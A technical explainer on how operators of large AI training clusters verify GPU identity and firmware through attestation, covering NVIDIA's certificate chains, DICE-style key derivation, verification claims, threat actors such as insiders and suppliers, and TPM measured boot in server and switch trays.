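# Hardware attestation in a large AI training cluster: verifying the identity and integrity of tens of thousands of accelerators

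## What an operator must establish about its accelerators

In hardware attestation, a device sends a cryptographically signed statement of its identity and the software it has loaded, and another machine checks that statement. In AI, the devices of most interest are accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training a model. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). According to NVIDIA, the leading maker of GPUs for AI, attestation proves that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. A large training run uses tens of thousands of these chips for weeks or months, and the company behind it may want to know, or have to show, which chips did the work.

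A company that owns its cluster has purchase orders, delivery notes and an inventory database, but it still needs cryptography to establish what is in the building. One reason is that the contents change. Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory put into service in 2013, had 18,688 GPUs. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that about 9,500 of these were replacements by July 2017. The laboratory's notes on its Titan data, in *SMC 2021 Data Challenge*, also describe GPUs that were removed from one location after a failure and installed in a different one after repair. Titan's cards had a manufacturing defect, so the proportion doesn't predict how many a new cluster will replace, but any owner who repairs machines has to track the same kinds of changes.

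That bookkeeping depends on people. The University of Iowa, for instance, asks staff who change data-centre equipment on their own to follow a reporting process, which it considers critical to keeping an accurate inventory. A technician who swaps two GPUs between neighbouring servers but records only one of the moves accidentally leaves the database wrong. Firmware drifts in a similar way, for example when an update sent to 4,000 servers fails on a dozen of them. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024), which describes the company's own data centres, attributes most failed attestations to bugs in software rollouts but allows that some might be malicious.

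Some of the errors are deliberate. A dishonest supplier can deliver a used or altered part as new, and a dishonest technician can steal a good GPU and install a worse one. Labels offer little protection against either. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises an indictment over the alleged smuggling of AI servers to China. Prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replica servers for inspection, and that one defendant and a broker removed serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and put them on the replicas. These allegations have not been tested at trial, but the method needs no special skill, and an auditor who checks stickers against a list would have trouble noticing it. Attestation instead identifies a chip by a secret key inside it, which can't be peeled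 off like a sticker.

### Four claims about a device

The statement "these accelerators trained this model" combines four claims, and good evidence for one may not support another. The identity claim is that each accelerator is the expected device. The integrity claim is that it runs the expected firmware with the expected configuration. The participation claim is that it took part in specific training steps, and the correctness claim is that it computed them correctly.

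Attestation directly verifies only a device's identity and integrity. A signed report contains the device's identity and hashes of its firmware, but normally not the name of a job or the number of a training step. A GPU can therefore pass every check and then sit idle while another does the work. To show that a verified device took part in a job, the operator also has to keep its own records of which device held which place in the job, and protect those records.

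Attestation provides even less evidence that an accelerator computes correctly, since a genuine chip with the right firmware can have a flaw in its circuits. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at Meta in which numerical errors and silent data corruption (wrong results from faulty hardware that raise no error) caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers. Nothing in the account suggests wrong parts or altered firmware, so all seven would presumably have passed attestation. When NVIDIA writes that attestation confirms that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended", the last phrase should therefore be read to mean only that the device has loaded the intended software.

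A manufacturer can vouch that a chip is genuine, but every genuine chip of that model would pass the same test, including one that belongs to somebody else. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference description of remote attestation, gives the example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. Similarly, a cluster operator needs its own list of devices to establish that a genuine GPU is the one it expects in a particular slot.

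### One attestation exchange

The procedure relies on three cryptographic tools. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, e.g., 256 bits. The same file always gives the same number, even a tiny change gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Two parties can therefore check that their firmware images match by comparing 64 hexadecimal characters instead of many megabytes. In attestation, a hash that a device takes of part of its own firmware or configuration is called a measurement.

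A digital signature depends on two long numbers generated together, a private key and a public key. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and the public key lets anyone check the signature but not produce one. If the private key never leaves a chip, a valid signature shows that the message came from that chip and that nobody has altered it since.

The checker still has to know whose public key it is using. For this it needs a certificate, a signed document in which one party, here usually the manufacturer, states that a public key belongs to a particular device. The key that signed the certificate may have its own certificate, and so on, forming a certificate chain that leads to a root key the checker already has on file. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an NVIDIA GPU has a unique private key fixed in its hardware, and a chain of five certificates connects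 its reports to a root certificate.

With these tools, an exchange runs as follows.

1. The verifier, a program that usually runs on another machine, generates a nonce, which is a fresh random number, and sends it to the device with a request for a report.
2. The device collects its measurements. It took most of them while starting up, when its root of trust (the small piece of hardware whose key and first code everything else relies on) hashed the first firmware before that firmware ran.
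3. The device signs the measurements together with the nonce and returns them. This signed set is the attestation report.
4. The verifier checks the certificates up to the root key, then the signature, then the nonce. It compares the measurements with its reference values, the hashes that a correct device should report.
5. The verifier decides pass or fail, and another system acts on the verdict. At Google, the job scheduler gives work only to machines that pass, and a failure sends an alert to the repair system, which tries to reinstall the machine's software automatically.

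The nonce stops an old report from passing as a new one. Suppose an attacker records a GPU's valid report on Monday and changes the GPU's firmware on Tuesday. Without a nonce, the attacker could submit Monday's report on Wednesday and pass. The verifier therefore chooses a new nonce for each check and rejects any report whose signature doesn't cover it.

A nonce establishes only when the device signed its report. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the device may have generated the measured values long before it signed them, and that its state can change immediately after the report. A pass is therefore evidence about the device's state at one moment, or at its last start-up, so a pass on the first day of a long training run is weak evidence about its state on the sixtieth.

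The comparison in step 4 is also limited, because a match shows only that the firmware is the version on the reference list. If that version has a flaw, the firmware will still match. The verifier also depends on whoever supplies the list. Under NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the company both vouches for its network cards and switches and publishes the measurements they should report.

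### Operators, tenants and adversaries

Much of the technology was developed for cloud tenants, who rent accelerators in buildings that someone else controls, rather than for cluster operators. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, list what such a tenant would like to know: whether the accelerator is the same physical machine over time, whether it matches the hardware class on the bill, and whether it runs at the advertised site. Ordinary tenants have no means of attesting many rented accelerators. Where attestation is available, it usually comes with confidential computing, a hardware mode that tenants need because it shields their workloads from a machine administrator who works for someone else.

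An operator that trains its own models on its own cluster also administers that cluster, so it has little need to hide the work from the administrator. Unlike a tenant, it can record the public key of every device on delivery, restrict who enters the halls, and pull a server out of its rack when a result looks odd. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes several attacks possible, so a verifier may reasonably trust devices on its owner's premises and distrust the same model elsewhere. They describe two ways to limit trust to one's own hardware. The owner can load each device's key directly into the verifier, or run a certificate service that vouches only for devices it owns, which scales better to many devices.

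These advantages hold only as long as the building and the staff can be trusted. Possible adversaries differ mainly in what they can access.

An outside intruder comes in over the network, and the baseboard management controller (BMC) is an attractive way in. This small computer manages a server independently of its main processor. It can restart the server and rewrite firmware, and security software on the main operating system does not detect its activity. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reported that tens of thousands of these controllers were reachable from the public internet. A serious operator keeps its BMCs on a closed network, but this is only partial protection. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* covered research presented in August 2026 that found the exposure was worse on internal networks than outside them. Flaws that SecurityWeek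 described in 2025 would let an attacker install lasting malicious firmware on some Supermicro controllers, and one of the flaws also defeated the controller's own root of trust. Such an intruder compromises the hardware's integrity but leaves every GPU in its slot, so an inventory check would find nothing.

An insider, such as a technician who swaps a part or an administrator who loads different firmware, may also be able to edit the inventory to match. Attestation catches a swap only if the person who handles the hardware cannot also change the list of expected devices. Google partly addresses this with an attestation policy for each machine, a signed document that lists its expected devices and firmware. Each policy has a revocation number so that nobody can quietly restore an old version. Anyone who controls the signing key or the records used to generate the policies remains a risk.

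Suppliers and repairers handle the hardware when the operator cannot watch. The US standards institute NIST (2022) lists counterfeiting, tampering, theft and the insertion of unexpected hardware and software among the risks in technology supply chains. A counterfeit GPU without a valid key fails the certificate check. A genuine GPU of the wrong model, or one that the repairer took from another customer's machine, passes that check but does not match the operator's list. Problems at the manufacturer are harder to detect because the chain of certificates ends at the manufacturer's root key. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers can forge the evidence if someone corrupts the process that puts keys into chips at the factory. The operator's verifier could not detect such a forgery through cryptographic checks.

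The last adversary is the operator itself, when a regulator, a customer or another government has to rely on its word. The operator's control of the building, which made its own checks more trustworthy, now gives it the time, access and expertise to deceive others, e.g., by showing them one set of machines and training on another. Attestation keeps some of its value here because the private key is inside the chip, and Birkholz and colleagues state that in many cases the owner of a device must not be able to extract or modify such keys. However, an owner with a laboratory may still be able to extract a key that is protected against remote attackers, and the alleged dummy servers suggest that some owners will go to considerable trouble to deceive others.

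### The example cluster

An example cluster has 32,768 GPUs in 4,096 servers, eight to a server, and runs a single training job for 90 days. This is close to the size of the Meta job with the seven faulty servers, which ran on about 32,000 GPUs, though larger sizes are in use, and Salpekar and colleagues also report tests with 98,000. If opening a server and reading a label took five minutes per GPU, checking the example cluster by hand would take about 2,700 hours of work, and parts would have moved before the check was finished.

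No single GPU could hold a large model or process its training data in reasonable time, so the software divides both among many GPUs. Each GPU fills a numbered place in the job, called its rank, which determines which part of the model it works on and which share of the data it receives. For simplicity, the ranks here run in one continuous series from 0 to 32,767, although Meta's system numbers them separately within each copy of the model. In each training step, the GPUs process a batch of data, calculate how the model's parameters should change, exchange these changes over the network and apply them.

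In the training runs that Salpekar and colleagues describe, a step takes about 20 seconds. At that pace, 90 days of uninterrupted training would give 388,800 steps and about 12.7 billion pairings of one GPU with one step. A record need not list each pairing, because the assignment of GPUs to ranks changes only occasionally, but it must capture every change. Such a record is also useful for routine debugging. When 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to absurd values in one of Meta's models, engineers used the parameters' position to identify the server responsible for them.

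The job periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state from which it can restart. The checkpoint contains the model's parameters, the working values of the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and the job's position in the training data. Meta's system writes one every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes. If a GPU fails in a conventional job, all ranks stop, a spare GPU takes over its rank, and all ranks reload the latest checkpoint.

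Different devices can therefore hold the same rank during a run, and some steps run twice. If the GPU at rank 5,000 fails during step 12,060, the job returns to the checkpoint from step 12,000 and repeats the lost steps with a different GPU at that rank. The logs then contain two devices at rank 5,000 for step 12,030. Both may be genuine and correctly attested, but only the replacement's work on that step went into the finished model.

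## How a GPU proves its identity and firmware

NVIDIA's attestation scheme is the best documented one for AI accelerators. The company publishes the source code of its attestation tools and parts of its Linux driver, but the firmware inside the GPU is closed. Much of what outsiders know about that firmware comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a reverse-engineering study by Zhongshu Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They tested a single H100, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA's Hopper generation. They added logging code to the open driver to capture the certificates and attestation reports that passed through it, and compared these with NVIDIA's patents, talks and forum answers. They observed the certificates and reports directly but had to infer most of the steps inside the chip.

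### From a fused secret to running firmware

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret number into fuses on each GPU. Burned fuses cannot be restored, so the secret survives every reset and firmware update. It gives the GPU its device identity key, a private key that distinguishes it from every other GPU. Citing NVIDIA's patents, Gu and colleagues report that only the GPU's SEC2 security processor can access that key. A talk at NVIDIA's 2023 developer conference instead assigned attestation to the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), and the researchers could not determine which description fits the H100. They argue that the difference does not affect security, since both processors are inside the design's trust boundary.

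An attestation report is only as trustworthy as the code that produces it, so the GPU uses secure boot to start from code that an attacker cannot replace. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the GPU runs only firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature, and that the hardware prevents changes to that firmware from when it loads until the next reset. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the H100's secure boot sequence, partly from the driver's messages and partly from an NVIDIA engineer's forum answer.

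1. Permanent code in the FSP's read-only memory checks the signature on the FSP's firmware. Some boards also have a separate security controller, made by Microchip, that checks the same firmware independently.
2. The driver, which runs on the server's main processor, tells the FSP where to find the first firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), the part that manages the GPU's resources. It also sends the firmware's hash and signature.
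3. The FSP copies this firmware, checks the signature and lets it run.
4. The first firmware loads the GSP's main program, checks it as well and starts it.
5. The GSP starts SEC2. The researchers could not observe this handover because it happens inside the chip.

The sequence may be different on later GPUs. The driver's code suggests that on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, SEC2 can start the GSP.

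Part of the GPU's firmware, the VBIOS (the equivalent of a computer's start-up firmware), sits in a memory chip on the card. The rest comes from the server's disk along with the driver, and a dishonest administrator can put any file on that disk. The GPU will not run the file without NVIDIA's signature, but the signature shows only who made the firmware. NVIDIA has signed many releases, some with flaws that later releases fixed, so the operator needs to know which one is running. The GPU therefore also measures its firmware and configuration.

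### Why the signing key depends on the firmware

Suppose a GPU signed all its reports with one permanent key that its firmware could use. An attacker who bypassed secure boot could load altered firmware, have it list the hashes of the correct firmware, and sign the false list. The signature would be valid and every hash would match.

NVIDIA's design makes this harder by deriving the signing key from the firmware. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU mixes its fused secret with certain firmware measurements to produce an attestation key, and it uses this key to sign reports. In simplified form,

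K = f(s, H(F))

where s is the fused secret, H(F) is the hash of the firmware F, and f is a function that nobody can practically run backwards. The same GPU with the same firmware always derives the same key. Altered firmware on that GPU gives an unrelated key, and so does the original firmware on a different GPU, because its secret is different. In designs of this kind, permanent code performs the calculation and then blocks access to the secret before it starts the next piece of firmware. The altered firmware therefore never has the two inputs it would need to calculate the original key.

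The attacker's GPU can still sign with its new key, so the verifier must be able to tell the keys apart. It uses the attestation certificate, which contains the new public key and a firmware identifier (FWID), a hash of the firmware used to derive the key. The device identity key signs this certificate. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a guide to attestation results, includes a check that the FWID matches the report. If altered firmware reports the correct firmware's hash, the report won't match the certificate, and if it reports its own hash, the report won't match NVIDIA's reference values.

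The standard form of this pattern is the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that develops specifications for trustworthy hardware. A device with DICE boots in layers. Each layer measures the next one, derives a new secret from its own secret and that measurement, and passes on only the new secret. A change in any layer therefore changes the keys of all the layers after it. Version 1.3 of the group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026) was a draft for public comment in July 2026.

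NVIDIA's public documents describe the layers more fully for the BlueField-3, one of its network processors, than for its GPUs. NVIDIA describes the fifth certificate in the BlueField-3's chain as containing a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the sixth as containing a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The sixth certificate's key signs the measurements. The term FWID comes from DICE, so its use in the GPU guide suggests that the GPUs follow the standard too. However, Gu and colleagues refer only to "specific firmware measurements" and do not list which ones are used to derive the GPU's key. Firmware that isn't used to derive the key can change without changing the key, so only the measurements in the report would reveal the change.

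Deriving the key this way also helps the operator recover from a security flaw. Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in one firmware release to steal a GPU's attestation key. If that firmware is an input to the key derivation, the GPU derives a new key, which the attacker does not have, once the operator installs a corrected release. The attacker can still use the stolen key to sign reports in the name of the old release, so the operator must also stop accepting that release.

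The operator's inventory should list the public half of each GPU's device identity key, which stays the same through firmware updates. A firmware update across the example cluster could give all 32,768 GPUs new attestation keys, and an inventory that listed the old ones would then match none of the GPUs.

### Five certificates and a revocation check

Gu and colleagues captured the five certificates that connect an H100's report to NVIDIA. They are, in order, the root certificate, which contains NVIDIA's root public key, and the model, provisioner, device identity and attestation certificates. The provisioner's key signs the device identity certificate when NVIDIA enrols the chip, and the device identity key then signs the attestation certificate. The GPU supplies the last two certificates, and the driver supplies the other three.

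The driver runs on a server that may be compromised, so the verifier discards the driver's copy of the root certificate and uses its own. Otherwise a malicious driver could supply an internally consistent certificate chain that ended at the attacker's root key.

A certificate normally remains valid until its expiry date, even if someone steals the corresponding private key. The verifier therefore checks the status of each certificate in the chain with an NVIDIA service, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). According to the claims guide, the status can be good, revoked or unknown, and the result includes the reason for a revocation. NVIDIA can also place a certificate on hold, which adds a warning to the result. Each request contains its own nonce, separate from the one in the GPU's report, and the service signs its response, so an attacker cannot reuse a "good" response from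 before a revocation.

This check is awkward for a cluster on a closed network. The command-line tool described in NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its attestation software lets the operator specify different addresses for the reference values and the revocation service. The operator can easily keep a local copy of the reference values because the files are signed. It cannot reuse stored revocation responses, because each response must contain the nonce from the current request. The operator must therefore either allow a narrow connection to NVIDIA or accept that it may learn of a revocation late.

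The chain also places a lot of trust in NVIDIA's signing keys. Anyone who stole the provisioner's key could certify fake GPUs that would pass the checks described so far. The Open Compute Project, a group in which companies share designs for data-centre equipment, gives this risk as one reason for an operator to run its own certificate service. A fake GPU would then have a valid NVIDIA certificate but none from the operator, provided that the operator certified the right devices on delivery. Another reason it gives is that the verifier can check devices from several makers against one root key.

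### One verification, step by step

To check one GPU in the example cluster, the verifier sends a nonce and receives an evidence file, which in NVIDIA's tool contains the driver version, the signed report and the certificates. The report consists of 64 measurement records and a short block of data that identifies the driver and VBIOS releases. Each record contains a code for the type of measurement, its size, and a hash of the measured firmware or configuration. A GPU has too much internal state to hash all of it, so the records cover only selected items that matter for security.

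The verifier first checks the certificate chain and confirms that NVIDIA has not revoked any of the certificates. It then compares the FWIDs, checks the signature on the report with the public key in the attestation certificate, and confirms that the report contains the nonce it sent. If these checks pass, the report is fresh and comes from a genuine NVIDIA GPU, but the verifier has not yet checked whether the measurements are right.

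The verifier gets its reference values from signed files that NVIDIA publishes, known as reference integrity manifests. The driver and the VBIOS have separate manifests because they have separate release schedules. A page on the IETF's wiki shows how to request the manifests from NVIDIA's public server. Each has an identifier built from the product and release, such as NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05 for driver release 535.104.05 on the H100's chip. The verifier reads the two release numbers from the GPU's report, downloads the corresponding manifests, and checks their signatures and certificates much as it checked the GPU's.

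The verifier then combines the two manifests, which contain values for numbered records, into one list. It checks that the manifests do not both have an active value for the same record, since it would have no way to choose between them. Finally, it compares each measurement with the values the list allows, and the GPU passes if every measurement matches.

The operator can run this procedure on its own machines or send the evidence to NVIDIA's remote service. That service, described in NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, fetches the manifests, does the comparison and returns a signed result. Intel offers a similar service for H100 and Blackwell B200 GPUs. An independent verifier protects against mistakes or dishonesty in NVIDIA's verification service, but the reference values still come from NVIDIA.

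A GPU can pass this check with a release that the operator has not approved, because the verifier chooses which manifests to download based on the GPU's own report. If the operator has approved driver release 570.86.15 for the whole cluster but one server still has 550.54.15, the GPU in that server reports the older release, the verifier fetches the corresponding manifest, and all the measurements match. The GPU then passes unless NVIDIA has revoked the certificate behind that manifest. Since a pass shows only that the firmware is a genuine release, the operator has to add its own rule about which releases it accepts. NVIDIA's tool accepts a policy file for such rules.

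The name "driver measurements" can also mislead. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that attestation still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified driver. The reply explained that these measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver itself. That makes sense, since the driver runs on the server's main processor and the GPU cannot independently inspect it. But the driver controls what work the GPU receives, so the operator has to attest the server separately, because tampered software can still direct a GPU that passes attestation.

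### What one mismatch reveals

Suppose the signature, nonce and certificates are all valid, but the hash in one record, say record 12, is not on the list of allowed values. The operator then knows that the item measured in that record differs from every version NVIDIA lists for that release. The operator can also see which of the two manifests covers the record, which helps narrow the search to either the VBIOS or the firmware that comes with the driver.

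The hash doesn't reveal how large the difference is, when the change happened, who made it, or whether it affects the results of training.

Secure boot makes an edited firmware file on the server's disk an unlikely cause of a mismatch, because the file's signature would no longer be valid and the GPU should refuse to run it. The operator would then see a GPU that doesn't work, not a mismatch. A mismatch on a working GPU more likely comes from firmware that NVIDIA signed but did not list for that release, an unusual configuration, or a change in the hardware. NVIDIA has described one harmless hardware change, a repair to the GPU's memory that changes its measurements. The most worrying explanation is that an attacker got past secure boot. In that case, the remaining 63 records are also suspect, because the attacker may control the code that collected them.

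The operator may also have trouble finding out which record failed. According to the claims guide, version 1.0 of the result format from NVIDIA's remote service identifies the mismatched records by number and includes their measured and expected values. The fields listed for version 3.0, the newest, show only whether the comparison as a whole succeeded. An operator that wants to investigate failures should therefore keep the original reports and manifests so that it can repeat the comparison record by record.

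### The fields of the result

The verifier returns its result as a list of claims, which are named fields with values. The table lists the main fields in version 3.0 of NVIDIA's guide.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | Whether the attestation as a whole succeeded |
| `eat_nonce` | The nonce for this attestation |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` | Whether the report contains the nonce that the GPU received |
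| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified` | Whether the signature on the report is valid |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain` | Expiry date, validity and revocation status of the GPU's certificates |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain-fwid-match` | Whether the FWID in the certificate matches the report |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version`, `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version` | The driver and VBIOS releases |
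| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-rim-signature-verified`, `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-rim-signature-verified` | Whether the signatures on the two manifests are valid |
| `measres` | Whether the measurements match the reference values |
| `secboot` | Whether secure boot is on |
| `dbgstat` | Whether the GPU's debugging facilities are on |
| `hwmodel` | The hardware model |
| `ueid` | An identifier for the device |

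The operator needs to decide which values to accept for some of these fields. For example, debugging facilities let engineers inspect and change a chip's internal state, which is useful in a test laboratory but would give an attacker the same access on a production GPU. A sensible policy therefore requires `dbgstat` to be "disabled". The policy should also specify the permitted driver and VBIOS releases.

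The `ueid` field is the natural one to compare with the inventory, but the guide describes it only as "Universal Entity Id". On delivery, an operator should confirm how this value relates to the device identity certificate and store both. The result doesn't include the GPU's server or slot, so two GPUs of the same model will both still pass if they are swapped.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

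Whether an operator can use all this in an ordinary training cluster depends on the generation of its GPUs.

NVIDIA documents attestation on Hopper GPUs as part of confidential computing. The server needs an Intel or AMD processor with matching security features, and the workload runs inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the server's administrator cannot read. Data moving between the main processor and the GPU passes encrypted through a shared area of memory, which takes extra time. NVIDIA's release notes also set minimum firmware versions for each model. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode for servers with eight Hopper GPUs, but it leaves traffic between those GPUs unencrypted. An operator that trusts its own administrators gains little from the secrecy and would adopt this setup mainly for the attestation reports.

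Public figures give little indication of how much this would slow a large training run. NVIDIA reports minimal overhead on Blackwell, but it measured inference, in which a finished model answers requests. Training moves far more data between servers.

A Hopper owner could in principle attest each GPU in confidential mode and then switch to ordinary mode for training. Gu and colleagues note that a mode change takes effect only after a reset, so the GPU would load its firmware again after the check. The identity evidence would remain valid because the fused secret does not change, but the firmware evidence would describe the previous start-up, not the one that ran the job.

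According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, a Blackwell GPU in confidential mode uses the same attestation software and verification steps as Hopper and returns the same claims. Blackwell's confidential mode improves on Hopper's by also encrypting traffic between the GPUs in a server.

The more important change for a cluster owner is that Blackwell supports attestation outside confidential mode. According to NVIDIA's *DEB Installation*, which gives instructions for the software behind its Fleet Intelligence monitoring service, the service's attestation supports only Blackwell and newer GPUs and applies to systems that are not in confidential mode. The software also runs on Hopper, but without attestation. NVIDIA's announcement of the service lists attestation for Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, but not for Hopper.

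The documentation for NVIDIA's general attestation software supports the same conclusion. It lists separate requirements for confidential computing and for "general GPU attestation (non-CC)", and the second list does not include a confidential virtual machine. That list requires "a supported NVIDIA GPU" without saying which models qualify, so a Hopper owner should ask NVIDIA whether attestation works in ordinary mode, or test it, before building a process around it.

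An intruder with administrator access to the server may be able to change the configuration of a GPU in ordinary mode after it has passed attestation. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers, the small storage locations through which software configures the chip, by making about 4.2 million reads across 16 megabytes of addresses. In ordinary mode, about 333,000 reads (7.94%) returned a non-zero value, compared with only 1,042 in confidential mode, where a hardware filter hides most registers from the server. The scan tested only reading, but the researchers note that administrators can also change registers in ordinary mode. They did not scan Blackwell, so its numbers may differ, but the same weakness should exist in any GPU that leaves its host in control.

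Neither mode fully protects against physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur include basic attacks in the scope of confidential computing, such as a device that listens on the connection between processor and GPU, but exclude sophisticated ones. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections, which is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. This exclusion matters mainly when the owner is the suspect.

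Less public information is available about Vera Rubin. NVIDIA states that attestation works, but the detailed reconstruction by Gu and colleagues covers only the H100. Vera Rubin's certificates and measurement records may well be similar to the H100's, but an operator should check this on real hardware before writing software that depends on them.

### Google's and AMD's designs

Google has two designs, which put the root of trust in different places. Google (2024) describes Titan as a separate, tamper-resistant chip on the server's motherboard. It sits between the memory that holds the start-up firmware and the components that need it, including the main processor and the BMC. From there, Titan can give the machine an identity, check firmware before it reaches several components, and block releases that Google has withdrawn, such as an old version with a known bug. Google's latest boards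 can rebuild a whole machine's firmware from one working Titan chip.

The drawback is that the firmware has to travel over wires on the board. Google points out that an attacker with physical access can tamper with this fairly slow connection and bypass the external chip's checks. Caliptra, the other design, avoids this problem because it is built into the processor's own silicon. It measures the processor's code and configuration and signs the measurements with a key unique to the device. Google says Caliptra is meant for CPUs, GPUs and TPUs, Google's own AI accelerators.

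An H100 board with the optional Microchip controller combines both approaches, with one root of trust beside the GPU and another inside it. The larger difference is that Caliptra is open source, so outsiders can read the design and look for mistakes, whereas Gu and colleagues had to infer even which of the H100's processors signs its reports. The buyer still has to trust the factory to make each chip match the open design. Google describes Caliptra's role in its TPUs only in general terms, without the certificates, records and reference values that an outsider would need to repeat a check.

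AMD publishes even less about its accelerators. A brochure for its Instinct MI350 series of AI GPUs advertises secure boot and "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation", which AMD says verifies that the GPU is authentic. AMD's leaflet for the related MI350P repeats the claim almost word for word. The mention of DICE suggests a key that depends on both a device secret and the firmware, as on NVIDIA's GPUs, but neither document explains the certificate chain, what the GPU measures, or how a customer obtains reference values.

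AMD's *SPDM Attestation* explains how to create a signed file of reference values for the MA35D, a video processing card, and how each value corresponds to a numbered measurement from the device. Before signing the contract, a buyer of Instinct GPUs should ask for the same information for those GPUs and a way to check for revoked certificates. Without reference values, the buyer could at best confirm that a GPU is genuine, but could not independently check whether its firmware is correct.

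## Attesting the server and rack around the GPU

A GPU's attestation report doesn't cover the driver that controls the GPU. That driver is part of the operating system's kernel, the core program with full control of the machine. Someone who alters the driver could make a GPU with unmodified firmware train on the wrong data or share its time with a second job, without changing its attestation report.

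In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the user who asked the question concluded that evidence about the driver has to come from attesting the CPU side. This requires the server to keep a record of what it loaded, stored where that software can't edit it.

### Measured boot and the TPM

Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own signing keys and a set of protected registers. In a measured boot, each piece of start-up software hashes the next piece and sends the hash to the TPM before starting it. The TPM combines these hashes in its platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only extend them:

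PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ m)

where m is the new measurement, ‖ joins the two values end to end, and H is the hash function. The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order. Suppose the third item in the sequence is a malicious boot loader. By the time it runs, its hash is already in the register, and it would have to break the hash function to find further measurements that lead to the value of a clean start. A restart clears the register, but the firmware then measures the boot loader again.

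To read the registers, a verifier sends the TPM a nonce, and the TPM returns a quote, a signed statement of the PCR values and the nonce. The table shows what each register covers on the processor in a GB200 switch tray, a unit that connects the GPUs in an NVIDIA rack, according to NVIDIA (2025). UEFI is the standard type of start-up firmware on servers.

| Register | What it covers | Does NVIDIA publish a reference value? |
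|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | Core start-up firmware and its built-in drivers | Yes |
| PCR1 | Configuration of the host platform | No |
| PCR2 | Code of UEFI drivers and applications | No |
| PCR3 | Configuration and data of those drivers and applications | No |
| PCR4 | Boot loaders for the operating system | No |
| PCR5 | Boot manager settings and the disk's partition table | No |
| PCR6 | Items specific to the manufacturer | No |
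| PCR7 | Secure boot policy | Yes |

This processor runs the switch, not the GPUs, but the register layout follows the Trusted Computing Group's standards, so a GPU server with a TPM should use its registers in much the same way.

A quote that matches both published values shows that the machine started with the right firmware and the right secure boot policy, which determines whose signatures the firmware accepts. It doesn't show which boot loader, kernel or driver came next. The operator can check some of this itself, since it chooses the software image for its servers and can record the correct PCR4 value from a clean machine.

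The forum user suggested two Linux features to cover the driver. The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can hash files, including drivers, as the system loads them, and extend a PCR with each hash. The other, dm-verity, checks every block of a read-only disk against a tree of hashes, so one root hash covers every file on the disk. If the boot measurements include that root hash, an altered driver causes either a different quote or a read error. dm-verity probably suits a training cluster better, because the example cluster's 4,096 servers could all start from one image with one root hash, while IMA's final PCR value depends on the order in which each server loaded its files.

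When a server runs its workload in a confidential virtual machine, the processor measures the virtual machine as it starts, which provides another source of evidence. Its image contains the GPU firmware that the driver loads, according to the forum reply, so the measurement presumably covers that firmware too.

All these methods record what the server loaded, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the running kernel can change the driver in memory without producing a new measurement. Measured boot also depends on the start-up firmware being unaltered. The TPM records whatever hashes it receives, so altered firmware could send it the hashes of the original version. A separate chip that checks the start-up firmware would reveal the change, and NVIDIA's newer racks have one.

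### Six keys in one switch tray

The GB200 combines NVIDIA's Grace CPUs with its Blackwell GPUs. In the rack-scale version, compute trays hold the CPUs, GPUs and network devices, and switch trays connect the GPUs to each other over NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes six signing keys in the switch tray. Five belong to external roots of trust, small security chips that each sit beside a component and measure its firmware, and the sixth is in the TPM.

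| Holder of the key | What it signs for | Form of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| BMC's root of trust | The BMC's firmware image | SPDM measurements |
| FPGA's root of trust | The file that configures the FPGA, a chip with programmable circuits | SPDM measurements |
| CPU's root of trust | The CPU's UEFI firmware | SPDM measurements |
| First NVLink switch chip's root of trust | That chip's firmware | SPDM measurements |
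| Second NVLink switch chip's root of trust | That chip's firmware | SPDM measurements |
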